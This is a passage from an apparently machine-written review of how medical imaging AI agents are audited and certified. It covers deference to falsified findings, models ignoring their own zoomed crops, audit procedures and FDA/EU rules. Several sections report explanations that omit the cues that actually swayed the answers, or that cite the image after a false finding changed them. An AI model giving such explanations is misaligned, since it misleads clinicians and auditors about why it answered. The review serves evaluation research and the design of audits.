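*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested this with 20 yes-or-no radiology questions. Four Claude models first answered from the image alone, then received a false finding, either from an analysis tool they could call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table shows how often the models gave up a correct answer.

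| Model | Correct at first | Gave it up after the tool's finding | Gave it up after the radiologist's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

Sonnet 5 looks more resistant to the tool than it was, because in 7 of its 15 cases it never called the tool and so never received the false finding. The radiologist's sentence was present in every case, but as ordinary text rather than tool output, so the experiment can't show whether the models deferred to the radiologist or to the format. The sample is also very small, though 10 of 13 correct answers is still a large share to lose after one added sentence.

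The patient record can have a similar effect. *ModaLens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues, 2026) put 14 questions about each of 3,199 chest X-rays to MedGemma-27B, then swapped the X-ray, usually for another one of the same patient. The swap changed 20.94% of the answers when the prompt had no radiology report, but only 4.26% when it included the original report. Warning the model that the report might be wrong made practically no difference. Most swaps left the correct answer the same, so a low rate of change isn't a fault in itself. However, in a version of the test with a slightly different prompt, answers changed no more often when the finding in question had changed than when it hadn't.

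It is sensible for a model to follow a report that describes the image it is analyzing, but an agent that searches the record by itself may find an old or irrelevant report. Irrelevant reports added by Restrepo and colleagues overturned fewer than 3% of the correct answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but up to 21% of those from Janus-Pro, a weaker open model.

### Whether models use their own crops

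A model that zooms in on the right region may still not base its answer on it. *EVADE* (2026) describes a medical agent that first answers from the full image. If its confidence is low, it picks the most relevant region, enlarges it and answers again from the close-up. The paper calls comparing the two answers "a test of evidence, not of text". The close-up contains different pixels, but the question is the same, so two answers based only on the question would also agree. Enlarging a random region as a control would show how much the choice of region matters.

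The most direct tests use everyday photographs and "thinking with images" models, which are trained to crop and zoom while they reason. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced each model's first crop with either one that contained the object in question or a random one that didn't, then checked whether the model's next statement about the crop was right.

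| Model | Reported the object in a crop without it | Denied the object in a crop that showed it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI (their own) | 2.2% | 8.7% |

CodeV's developers had rewarded it for zooming to the right place. *CodeV* (2025) counts tool use as faithful when the crop contains the object and the final answer is correct. The new test shows that a model can meet both conditions and still produce text that denies what is in the crop.

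Zhao and his co-authors also repeated DeepEyes's training to find out how this happens. During training, the model's accuracy without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, and the share of empty crops in which it reported the object rose from 51.7% to 100%. They think this happened because training rewarded only the final answer, so the model lost nothing by ignoring the crop once it could answer from the full photograph. They trained FaithTwI on questions where the right crop improved the model's answers. FaithTwI did much better, though it still reported the object in 18% of its own crops that had missed it. Its training also included unanswerable questions and a reward for not zooming when zooming was unnecessary, so the choice of questions may not explain all of the improvement.

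Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, replaced every crop with a random part of the same photograph and measured the effect on final answers. DeepEyes's accuracy was 83.3% with its own crops and 83.8% with random ones, so the two studies agree about that model. Mini-o3's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 23.6%, but some of that drop came from unfinished runs. It reached the limit on tool calls in 85% of runs, often because it detected that a crop was wrong and kept requesting another. When the researchers forced an answer at the limit, accuracy recovered only partly. An auditor who uses random crops should count unfinished runs separately from wrong answers, to avoid overstating the model's reliance on its crops.

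They also measured the effect of a single crop with everything before it frozen. Let *g* be the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one. The *visual evidence gain* is

gain = *g*(after the real crop) − *g*(after a random crop)

In DeepEyes, the real crop raised *g* by 0.412 on average, but a random crop raised it by 0.359, so the crop's content contributed only 0.053. Zooming made the model more confident whatever the crop contained. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the gain was 0.198. It was about zero in the 64% of calls where the model was already almost certain before the crop arrived, and averaged 0.55 in the rest.

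A gain of zero can therefore mean that the crop was unnecessary. It doesn't show that the model used evidence outside the relevant region, because the model may have read that region in the full image. *R^2* (2026) similarly tells annotators that neither a correct answer nor a crop of the right region proves that the crop was needed.

The single-crop test needs access to the model's probabilities. Swapping all the crops needs only control over what the tools return, so a hospital that runs the tools itself could do it with a closed model. The auditor can apply the same approach to other tools, for example by shifting the box that a localisation program returns.

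The medical evidence is more limited but similar. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, the nine commercial models that still reported 41–62% of findings that had been erased had tools for zooming and adjusting contrast. When Gurram refused MedScope-4B's requests for those tools, its Evidence Sensitivity Gap (ESG) barely changed, from 0.758 to 0.753, but its accuracy on images with an intact lesion fell by about 5 percentage points. The tools helped the model find real lesions, but they didn't make its answers depend more on whether a lesion was there.

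### Boxes and stated reasoning

Some audits compare the region a model points to with the correct one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) sorts answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether the region is. This exposes correct answers paired with an irrelevant region, but the model may not have based its answer on the region, even when the region is correct. An early version of MedScope-4B made 45 false reports after Gurram had erased lesions with Stable Diffusion, and in 41 of them it drew its box where the lesion had been. The eraser may have left some abnormal tissue there. If it didn't, the model located a lesion that was no longer in the image. In either case, the auditor has to hide or edit the contents of the box to learn whether they affect the answer.

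Developers can also give a model boxes to reason from. *S-Chain* (2025) found that a medical model given box coordinates as text often named the anatomy but paid little attention to the coordinates. Heatmaps don't solve the problem, because in every medical VLM tested in *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), they failed to track which parts of the image changed the answer.

A model's written explanation may leave out the cue that swayed its answer. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked models which of two objects was closer to the camera, and added cues such as a written hint or a thicker outline around one object. Most models almost never mentioned a cue that had changed their answer. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning did so more often, but less for visual cues than for written ones. Some explanations argued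 for the right answer and then abruptly gave the wrong one, which is a warning sign auditors can look for in logs.

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, show that counting such admissions can mislead, because a model can mention its cues more often while also making more errors. They took 50 pictures in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had correctly named the colour of a shape and added marks that suggested a wrong colour. The model then chose the wrong colour in 44 pictures and didn't mention the marks in 40 of those. When a written hint also suggested the wrong colour, errors rose to 49, but only 6 explanations mentioned neither the hint nor the marks. In 35 of the 49, the explanation mentioned the hint but not the marks.

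Asking the models to state their evidence and any cues first didn't reliably reduce errors, which rose in 7 of 12 comparisons and fell in 3. Among newer models, GPT-6 Luna followed the misleading cues in 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 pictures of shapes and mentioned them every time. These cues openly recommended an answer, and a model is probably even less likely to mention one that doesn't, such as a scanner's grain.

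The medical explanations in the study by Roy and colleagues were no better. After a model gave up a correct answer, its explanation almost never mentioned a conflict with the new finding and usually cited the image. For example, Opus 5 first described both halves of the diaphragm as normally domed, but described the dome as lost after it was given a false finding attributed to a radiologist. A language model classified these explanations and no person checked its labels, but the contradiction in this example is clear from the two descriptions. The no-image tests showed that models can write equally convincing descriptions of images they never received.

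### The abstention ceiling

An agent that refers doubtful cases to a doctor will make fewer false reports. Whether it also becomes better at telling an erased lesion from an intact one is a separate question, and Gurram proves a limit on this. Let *S* be all the signals a decision rule can use, such as the model's answers, its confidence and the outputs of its tools. For any rule that uses only *S*,

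ESG ≤ TV(*S* after erasure, *S* after the control edit)

TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the two groups in how often any set of signals occurs. This limit is the *abstention ceiling*. No rule applied to existing signals can separate erased from intact lesions better than those signals do, because the rule only sorts signals into "deny or refer" and "report" and can't distinguish two cases that produce the same signals.

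Suppose the only signal is the model's confidence that a lesion is present.

| Confidence | After erasure | After the control edit (lesion intact) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 20% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| High | 10% | 50% |

If the agent denies the lesion at low confidence and reports it otherwise, its ESG is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. If it also refers medium-confidence cases, its ESG is still 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, the highest any rule can achieve with this signal. Referring these cases reduces false reports of erased lesions from 40% to 10%, but it also reduces the share of intact lesions reported from 80% to 50%.

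An auditor therefore shouldn't take fewer false reports as evidence that the model uses the image better. Referral can still be useful, since a doctor may get the referred cases right.

The experiments fit the theory. Gurram split the validation cases into two halves and screened the 270 decision rules on them. Of the first 128 rules, which combined outputs the system had already produced, 19 met the criteria on the first half and none on the second. The other 142 added evidence such as mirrored copies, close-ups and a second VLM's opinion, and none met the criteria even on the first half. With TELEA erasures, the best of these 142 raised a score that rewards correct answers and cautious referrals from 0.444 to 0.686. The ESG stayed between 0.55 and 0.61, compared with 0.60 before.

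Changing the model can change the signals themselves, but most of Gurram's twelve variants of the training or the system also reduced false reports but missed more lesions, or the reverse. One attempt to adapt the image encoder left a model that answered from the question alone. It always reported tumours and always denied polyps, so its ESG was zero. Reinforcement learning came closest to an exception. It raised ESG by 0.08 on one external dataset but missed the preset target for false reports. Most variants were trained only once, on one small model, so modest improvements may have gone undetected.

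### A second agent as a checker

Two of the twelve variants were teams of agents. One agent answered the question, another described the image without knowing the question, a third outlined possible lesions, a fourth checked the answer and a fifth made the decision. The checker erased the area inside the first agent's box and asked the question again.

The checker withdrew about 80% of reports after erasing their box and kept about 95% after a control edit. But the first agent rarely drew a box when it made a false report, so the checker usually had nothing to erase. At external centres, the first team's accuracy on images with an intact lesion was 51%, compared with 77% for a single model from the first training stage. The second team had the highest overall score on the main test, where its checker used the same erasing program that had made the test images. With other erasing programs,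 its ESG was no better than the comparison model's, and its rate of reporting erased lesions was 6 percentage points higher.

A second agent can raise the best achievable performance only if it extracts information from the image that the first agent's signals lack. Two agents built on similar models may favor the same answers based on the question alone, or react to the same drain in the image, in which case their agreement adds little.

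### The 48 missed pneumothoraxes

MedScope-4B had the best ESG in the main test, but in an external collection it missed collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in all 48 X-rays that showed it, confidently answering "no" each time. Its low rate of false reports didn't reveal this failure, because a model that never reports a collapsed lung also won't report one that has been erased from the image.

The likely cause is its training data. In the first training stage, only 54 of about 7,000 chest X-ray examples asked about pneumothorax. The right answer was "no" in 80% of those, and the positive examples came from four images. After that stage, the model still found pneumothorax in 40% of the 42 X-rays that Gurram recovered at full resolution. The last stage, which mixed in general medical questions, reduced this to zero. The validation set contained no pneumothorax lesions, so the check used to choose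 the final model couldn't detect the loss.

Gurram then retrained the model, adding 150 patients with pneumothorax and 150 without to every stage. In new patients, the retrained model found 53 of 100 pneumothoraxes and wrongly reported one in 5 of 100 patients who had none. Its ESG at the external centres rose from 0.60 to 0.74, although it fell on one set of brain tumours. The added training data helped where the 270 decision rules had not, but this was a single training run, done after Gurram had discovered the failure.

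### Auditing one episode from image to answer

Suppose an emergency patient has a collapsed right lung and already has a drain. A note in the record mentions the drain. The agent receives the X-ray and the question "Is there a collapsed lung?", zooms in on the upper right lung and calls a classifier, which returns "positive". It then answers "yes", draws a box around the upper right lung and explains that the edge of the lung is visible, all of which appears correct.

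The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Save the full log, then repeat the run 20 times unchanged to measure random variation.
2. Erase the collapse from the X-ray and run the agent live. Do the same with a control edit.
3. Return to the original X-ray and change the crop, the record and the classifier's output one at a time, with the other inputs frozen.
4. If one of these changes the answer, find out what produced that input. Here the auditor erases the drain, first live and then with the classifier's output frozen at "positive". In both runs, the crops must come from the edited X-ray, or the drain may still be visible in them.
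5. Compare the box and the explanation with the results.

The invented results might look like this:

| What the auditor changed | Classifier's output | "Yes" answers in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Positive | 19 |
| Collapse erased, live | Positive | 18 |
| Control edit, live | Positive | 19 |
| Crop taken from the other lung, frozen | Positive | 19 |
| Note about the drain removed, frozen | Positive | 18 |
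| Classifier's output reversed, frozen | Negative | 4 |
| Drain erased, live | Negative | 5 |
| Drain erased, classifier's output frozen | Positive | 18 |

Erasing the collapse hardly affects the answer, while reversing the classifier's output usually changes it. Erasing the drain changes the answer only if the classifier's output can change in response. The drain therefore decides this case through the classifier, and the box and the explanation point to evidence that made no measurable difference. Telling the agent to look more carefully would not fix the classifier. The hospital should replace or retrain the classifier and then rerun the same tests. It also needs to repeat the decisive tests on the number of patients it chose in advance, because with another patient the agent may skip the classifier and rely on the note.

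## What certification asks for and what an audit can support

In the last example, the auditor discovered the agent's reliance on the drain only by erasing the drain from the image, a test regulators don't normally ask for. As of late 2026, device rules in the United States and Europe are mainly about how well a product performs and for which patients, with much less about which evidence in the image it uses.

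### The American draft on AI devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including diagnostic software. Its general recommendations for AI devices have been in draft since January 2025. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, the agency made finalising them a priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October. Even final FDA guidance isn't legally enforceable, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out, but companies have good reason to follow it because the agency reviews their applications.

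In the draft, the FDA recommends that a product's labelling describe the test data, including the study sites, the sample size and the performance criteria set in advance. Every performance figure should have a confidence interval. Companies should also report results for important subgroups, generally by patient characteristics (such as age, sex and disease severity), geographic site and the equipment that collected the data. A legal summary, Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, adds that the data used to validate performance should come from different sites than the training data. The draft recommends external-site data and subgroup results but can't require them.

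Separate results for each site would have exposed the inflated score of the pneumonia network that recognised its hospitals. But a company could report results by age, sex, site and scanner and still miss that the collapsed-lung network did much better on patients with chest drains, because drains aren't among the subgroups listed. The list only gives examples, so an FDA reviewer could still ask for results with and without drains.

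The agency's draft acknowledges the wider problem that models may rely on correlations that don't correspond to a plausible biological mechanism. As remedies, it suggests clear information for users, representative data and subgroup testing. Its list of items for the labelling doesn't include an occlusion or erasure test.

### An exam modelled on medical training

Vision-language agents are harder to fit into this system because they accept open-ended questions and their answers vary. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on devices that use AI to produce text or images. Its official page states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for evidence. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, whose advice differed widely. The law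 firm Covington warned in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years, although the FDA has since made drafting guidance on generative AI another priority for fiscal 2027.

The paper's main idea is to assess a device roughly as medicine assesses doctors, who take exams, practise under supervision and face later checks. A device would first go through standard tests, which the FDA calls benchmarking, and then "clinical confirmation" under realistic conditions. Monitoring would continue after it went on sale. As the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains, the FDA would assess the finished product as hospitals use it, rather than the general-purpose model inside it. Assessing the whole product would suit the agent in the last example, because its fault was in a classifier it called.

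The consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover. None of them tests which evidence a model uses, but several could include such a test. The suggestions in the last column of the table don't come from the FDA.

| Element | What the FDA wants to test | A test of evidence that would fit |
|---|---|---|
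| Calibration and deferral | False confidence | Leave out the image and count invented findings |
| Information gathering and analysis | Missed possibilities, settling on a diagnosis too early | Erase the finding and compare with a control edit |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, order of inputs | Swap side markers, or add and erase a drain |
| Subgroup performance | Demographics, dialects, literacy | Compare patients with and without the suspected cue |
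| Agentic competencies | Planning, recognising tool errors, human checkpoints | Reverse one tool's finding with the other inputs frozen |

The FDA describes five approaches to clinical confirmation: testing on past patients' data, shadow deployment, conversations with actors playing patients, review by clinicians, and prospective studies. In shadow deployment, the device runs on live cases but doctors don't see its output. This would be particularly useful for imaging because the cases would include patients who haven't been treated yet. The hospital would still have to record which patients had a drain and report their results separately.

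The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells services to device companies, strongly supports this trade and argues that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Lenz (2026) is more doubtful. She writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but, in her firm's experience, has been reluctant to make it.

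Whether monitoring catches a fault depends on what the hospital measures. The hypothetical drain detector classified 962 of 1,000 patients correctly, so it would usually pass a monthly check that required 95% accuracy. Only 2% of those patients had an untreated collapsed lung. A random sample of 100 X-rays would include two such cases on average, and 13% of samples would include none. A reviewer who selected 20 untreated cases would find the fault.

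### Europe, Britain and hospital schemes

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires an independent assessment before companies can sell most diagnostic software. For AI products that need this assessment, the EU's AI Act also requires accuracy, robustness, and data that are suitably representative and take account of the geographical setting of use. A regulator could cite these requirements to ask for results by site and subgroup, but neither law prescribes a test of which part of an image a model uses. The AI Act's requirements were originally set to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028.

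European approval did not prevent the false alarms that scale bars caused in the marketed skin-cancer classifier.

Britain's device regulations date from 2002, long before models of this kind, and don't prescribe such a test either. In October 2026, officials from the FDA and the British regulator, the MHRA, discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

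Voluntary schemes tend to accredit the hospital rather than the model. The American College of Radiology, for example, recognises departments that keep an inventory of their AI tools, choose them carefully and monitor them. A department could meet those criteria without testing whether a model relies on a drain by erasing it from the image. Large academic hospitals often do their own checks. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that such centres examine AI tools closely, but that it is often unclear who has to make sure performance doesn't decline later.

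### The products and their evidence

American regulators apparently haven't authorised any vision-language model that drafts radiology reports. According to MedTech Dive, a US health department spokesperson said the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which used generative AI. However, Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared an UpDoc product with a language model in December 2025. The two statements may be compatible, because UpDoc's product makes decisions by a fixed protocol and uses the language model only for conversation. UpDoc follows up with patients between visits, so the clearance isn't a precedent for reading scans.

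A product can also contain a large general-purpose model without writing reports. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA cleared chest X-ray software that is built on such a model and marks suspected abnormalities on the image. An auditor could check both the software's answers and its marks.

Several report-drafting tools have the FDA's "breakthrough designation", which gives companies closer contact with the agency during development but doesn't permit them to sell the tool. One is an Aidoc feature that would cover more than 100 findings on chest X-rays, according to Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*. Another belongs to a subsidiary of Radiology Partners. Harrison.ai announced its own designation in late November and stated that only 16% of devices with the designation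 have gone on to be authorised (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

Harrison.ai's tool receives the current image, earlier images, the patient's history and earlier reports. In a pilot study, its drafts reduced radiologists' reporting time by 49%. In internal tests on 14 findings, the drafts included on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. These results are useful, but they don't show how often the drafts included findings that weren't in the image, or how much of their content came from the earlier reports. Reliance on earlier reports matters because other vision-language models have followed accompanying text even when it contradicted the image. Changing the image while keeping the text, and then changing the text while keeping the image, would help to show how much the drafts depend on each.

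Public evidence on authorised devices has often been thin. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviewed 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2015 to 2020, many of them for imaging. For 93 of them, the public summary did not report an evaluation at more than one site. Of the 41 devices with a reported number of sites, four had been evaluated at one site and eight at two. Some companies may have had multi-site results that they did not publish, and the count is now old. Hospitals still have reason to ask how many sites were used instead of assuming that authorisation implies several.

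### Certifying by performance

Some people would certify a model on measured performance alone, if the tests cover enough hospitals and patients. Medicine already works this way in other areas. Doctors use lithium for bipolar disorder because trials show that it works, although researchers still disagree about how. Licensing boards don't require radiologists to explain every judgement, and radiologists probably couldn't. The FDA's proposed exam is based on the same reasoning. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that with generative AI, "we're moving past a place" where anyone can see completely how a model works.

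Patients also care about performance. If a model finds glaucoma from nerve damage outside the optic disc, patients benefit even though clinicians mainly look at the disc. A rule requiring evidence from the expected region could keep that model off the market. Testing at new hospitals can also expose a harmful cue that nobody suspected, whereas editing an image tests only the cue the auditor chose.

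Tests of which evidence a model uses can also be wrong. After a program erased a finding from images, trainee doctors still reported it in more than half of their reads. One model trained on erased images learned to treat signs of editing as a sign of health. If certification depended on an erasure test, developers would train for it, and some models would probably learn to pass it without learning to recognize the disease.

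### Certifying by evidence

Others would require developers to show that a model relies on the right evidence, because a correlation can hold at every test hospital and break later. The drain detector would pass at any hospital where doctors take the X-ray after inserting the drain, but its score would collapse if they began taking the X-ray first.

A large number of patients doesn't make up for a small number of hospitals. Suppose a model passes at four randomly chosen hospitals. If it would fail at a share *h* of all hospitals, the chance of four passes is (1 − *h*)⁴. Setting this to 0.05 gives *h* ≈ 0.53, so four passes show, with 95% confidence, only that the model would fail at no more than about half of hospitals. Showing with the same confidence that *h* is below 10% takes 29 hospitals without a failure. Developers rarely choose their test sites at random, which weakens the guarantee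 further.

The comparisons with drugs and doctors are also weaker than they seem. A model's output can depend on which company made the hospital's scanner, but lithium's effect on the body doesn't. A radiologist who has learned to look for drains can notice that a patient doesn't have one and look again at the lung. A model also has the same faults at every hospital that uses it.

Drug trials isolate a cause even when the mechanism is unknown. A placebo shows how much patients improve without the active ingredient. A control edit similarly shows how much a model's answer changes when the image is edited but the finding is still there. Asking for an erasure test therefore means asking for about the same kind of evidence that regulators already expect for a drug, not for a full explanation of the model.

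### Where the two views differ

The two sides should agree about known cues. For example, if the test includes enough patients with an untreated collapsed lung, the model's sensitivity in those patients is evidence of both how well it performs and whether it relies on the chest drain. They disagree about whether testing what evidence the model uses can predict failures from unknown cues, or from changes at a hospital after the test, better than more performance data would.

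Researchers could settle this by testing, say, 60 chest X-ray models at several hospitals and measuring how each model's outputs change when they erase the finding or common cues from the image. They would then follow the models for a few years as hospitals replaced scanners and changed their routines. If the erasure tests predicted which models got worse, even among models with equally good multi-site results, regulators would have a strong reason to require them. Otherwise, the tests would add cost without protecting patients.

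The evidence so far is mixed on whether models that focus on the relevant region perform better at other hospitals. A fracture network trained without bounding boxes did badly at other hospitals, and the same kind of network had located collapsed lungs poorly at its own hospital. But in another study, the networks whose heatmaps best matched the experts' masks were not reliably the ones that kept performing well elsewhere. MedScope-4B scored highest for dependence on the lesion but still missed all 48 collapsed lungs in an outside collection, so an evidence score can't replace a performance test.

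Regulators could already justify requiring separate results for patients who have a known cue without the disease or the disease without the cue, and tests on edited images where such patients are too rare. A general pass mark for evidence scores is harder to defend until someone has shown that the scores predict failures. Lenz similarly complains that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how companies should arrive at acceptance criteria for products whose outputs vary.

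### Closed models and silent updates

Many medical products will probably be built on another company's closed model. Outsiders can't use causal patching on such a model, but they can still hide regions, edit images, swap records and, if they run the tools themselves, change what the tools return. Those tests are enough to show whether a drain changes the model's answer.

The FDA has suggested a voluntary file in which the developer of the underlying model gives the agency confidential information. According to Innolitics, the file could include the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare, results by subgroup and a commitment to announce updates. The device company could refer to the file in its application, but would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The model developer could also include patching results, or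 let an independent inspector do the patching. Because the file is voluntary, however, a developer with an embarrassing result has little reason to submit it.

Updates are a more urgent problem. The FDA covers planned changes in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance that it first issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. A company describes what it intends to change and how it will test the result. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This works for a company that retrains its own model every year, but planning for an update that another company makes without warning is much harder.

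The law firm Arnold & Porter reports in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA is considering several options for changes by outside developers, from a note in the manufacturer's own records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Covington adds that the agency has asked how contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect such updates. The best protection is a contract that keeps the model at a fixed version until the manufacturer has tested the next one.

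A hospital can also check for changes itself by running the same test cases every night and comparing the answers, as Innolitics proposes. If an update changes the answer in 1% of cases, a fixed set of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one changed answer. If it changes the answer in 0.1% of cases, the chance is 26%. The hospital first has to measure how often an unchanged model's answers differ between runs, or it will raise alarms over random variation.

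The nightly set should include the edited images and control edits from the audit, because ordinary images won't always show a change in what the model relies on. If an update makes the model rely on the drain instead of the lung, its answers will stay the same for patients who have both a drain and a collapsed lung. The set should also cover every certified finding, since an update can make a model stop detecting one of them, as MedScope-4B's last training stage did with collapsed lungs.

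### What a certificate could state

An honest certificate would describe one version of one product, used for a stated purpose. The example below is invented.

| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Product | Agent 3.2, with fixed versions of the underlying model, classifier, instructions and decision threshold |
| Finding and use | Collapsed lung on frontal chest X-rays of adults in emergency departments, where a doctor also reads every image |
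| Sites | Four hospitals that supplied no training data, with two makes of scanner; results for each hospital attached |
| Sensitivity without a drain | 180 of 200 patients (90%; 95% confidence interval 85–93%) |
| Sensitivity with a drain | 190 of 200 patients (95%; 91–97%) |
| Specificity | 1,840 of 2,000 patients (92%; 91–93%) |
| Erasure test | Denied or referred 172 of 200 erased findings and, in other patients, 24 of 200 intact ones after a control edit; Evidence Sensitivity Gap 0.74 (0.67–0.81); two radiologists checked the erasures |
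| Side markers | Swapping the marker changed no answers in 400 patients (true rate below 0.75%, with 95% confidence) |
| Not tested | Children, other makes of scanner, other findings, cues not listed here |
| Valid until | 12 months from issue, or the first change listed below |

The certificate should lapse if the company or its supplier changes the underlying model, a tool, the instructions, the threshold or the way the software resizes images. It should also lapse at a hospital that installs an untested make of scanner, uses the product for a different group of patients or starts treating patients before the X-ray. The company could restore the certificate by repeating the relevant tests. A new threshold might only require recalculating the results from stored scores, while a new underlying model would require the full audit.

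Each figure applies only to the patient population sampled. If the 400 patients in the marker test came equally from the four hospitals, the bound for any single hospital is about 3%, rather than 0.75%. None of these bounds applies to a fifth hospital with a different routine, which would need at least a small test of its own.

A certificate with more claims is also more likely to contain a false one. If it contains 20 independent bounds, each with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 64%. To have 95% confidence in all 20 together, the auditor can allow each a 0.25% chance of error. If the model has no failures on *n* patients, the upper bound on its failure rate then rises from about 3/*n* to 6/*n*, so showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 600 patients instead of 300. An auditor who can't test that many patients should make fewer claims or state that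 the 95% confidence applies to each bound separately.

From these results, the certificate could state that erasing the collapse usually changed the agent's answer, that swapping the marker didn't, and that the agent found 90% of untreated cases at four named hospitals. Even together, the results wouldn't justify stating that the agent "uses the lung" or "contains no shortcuts".
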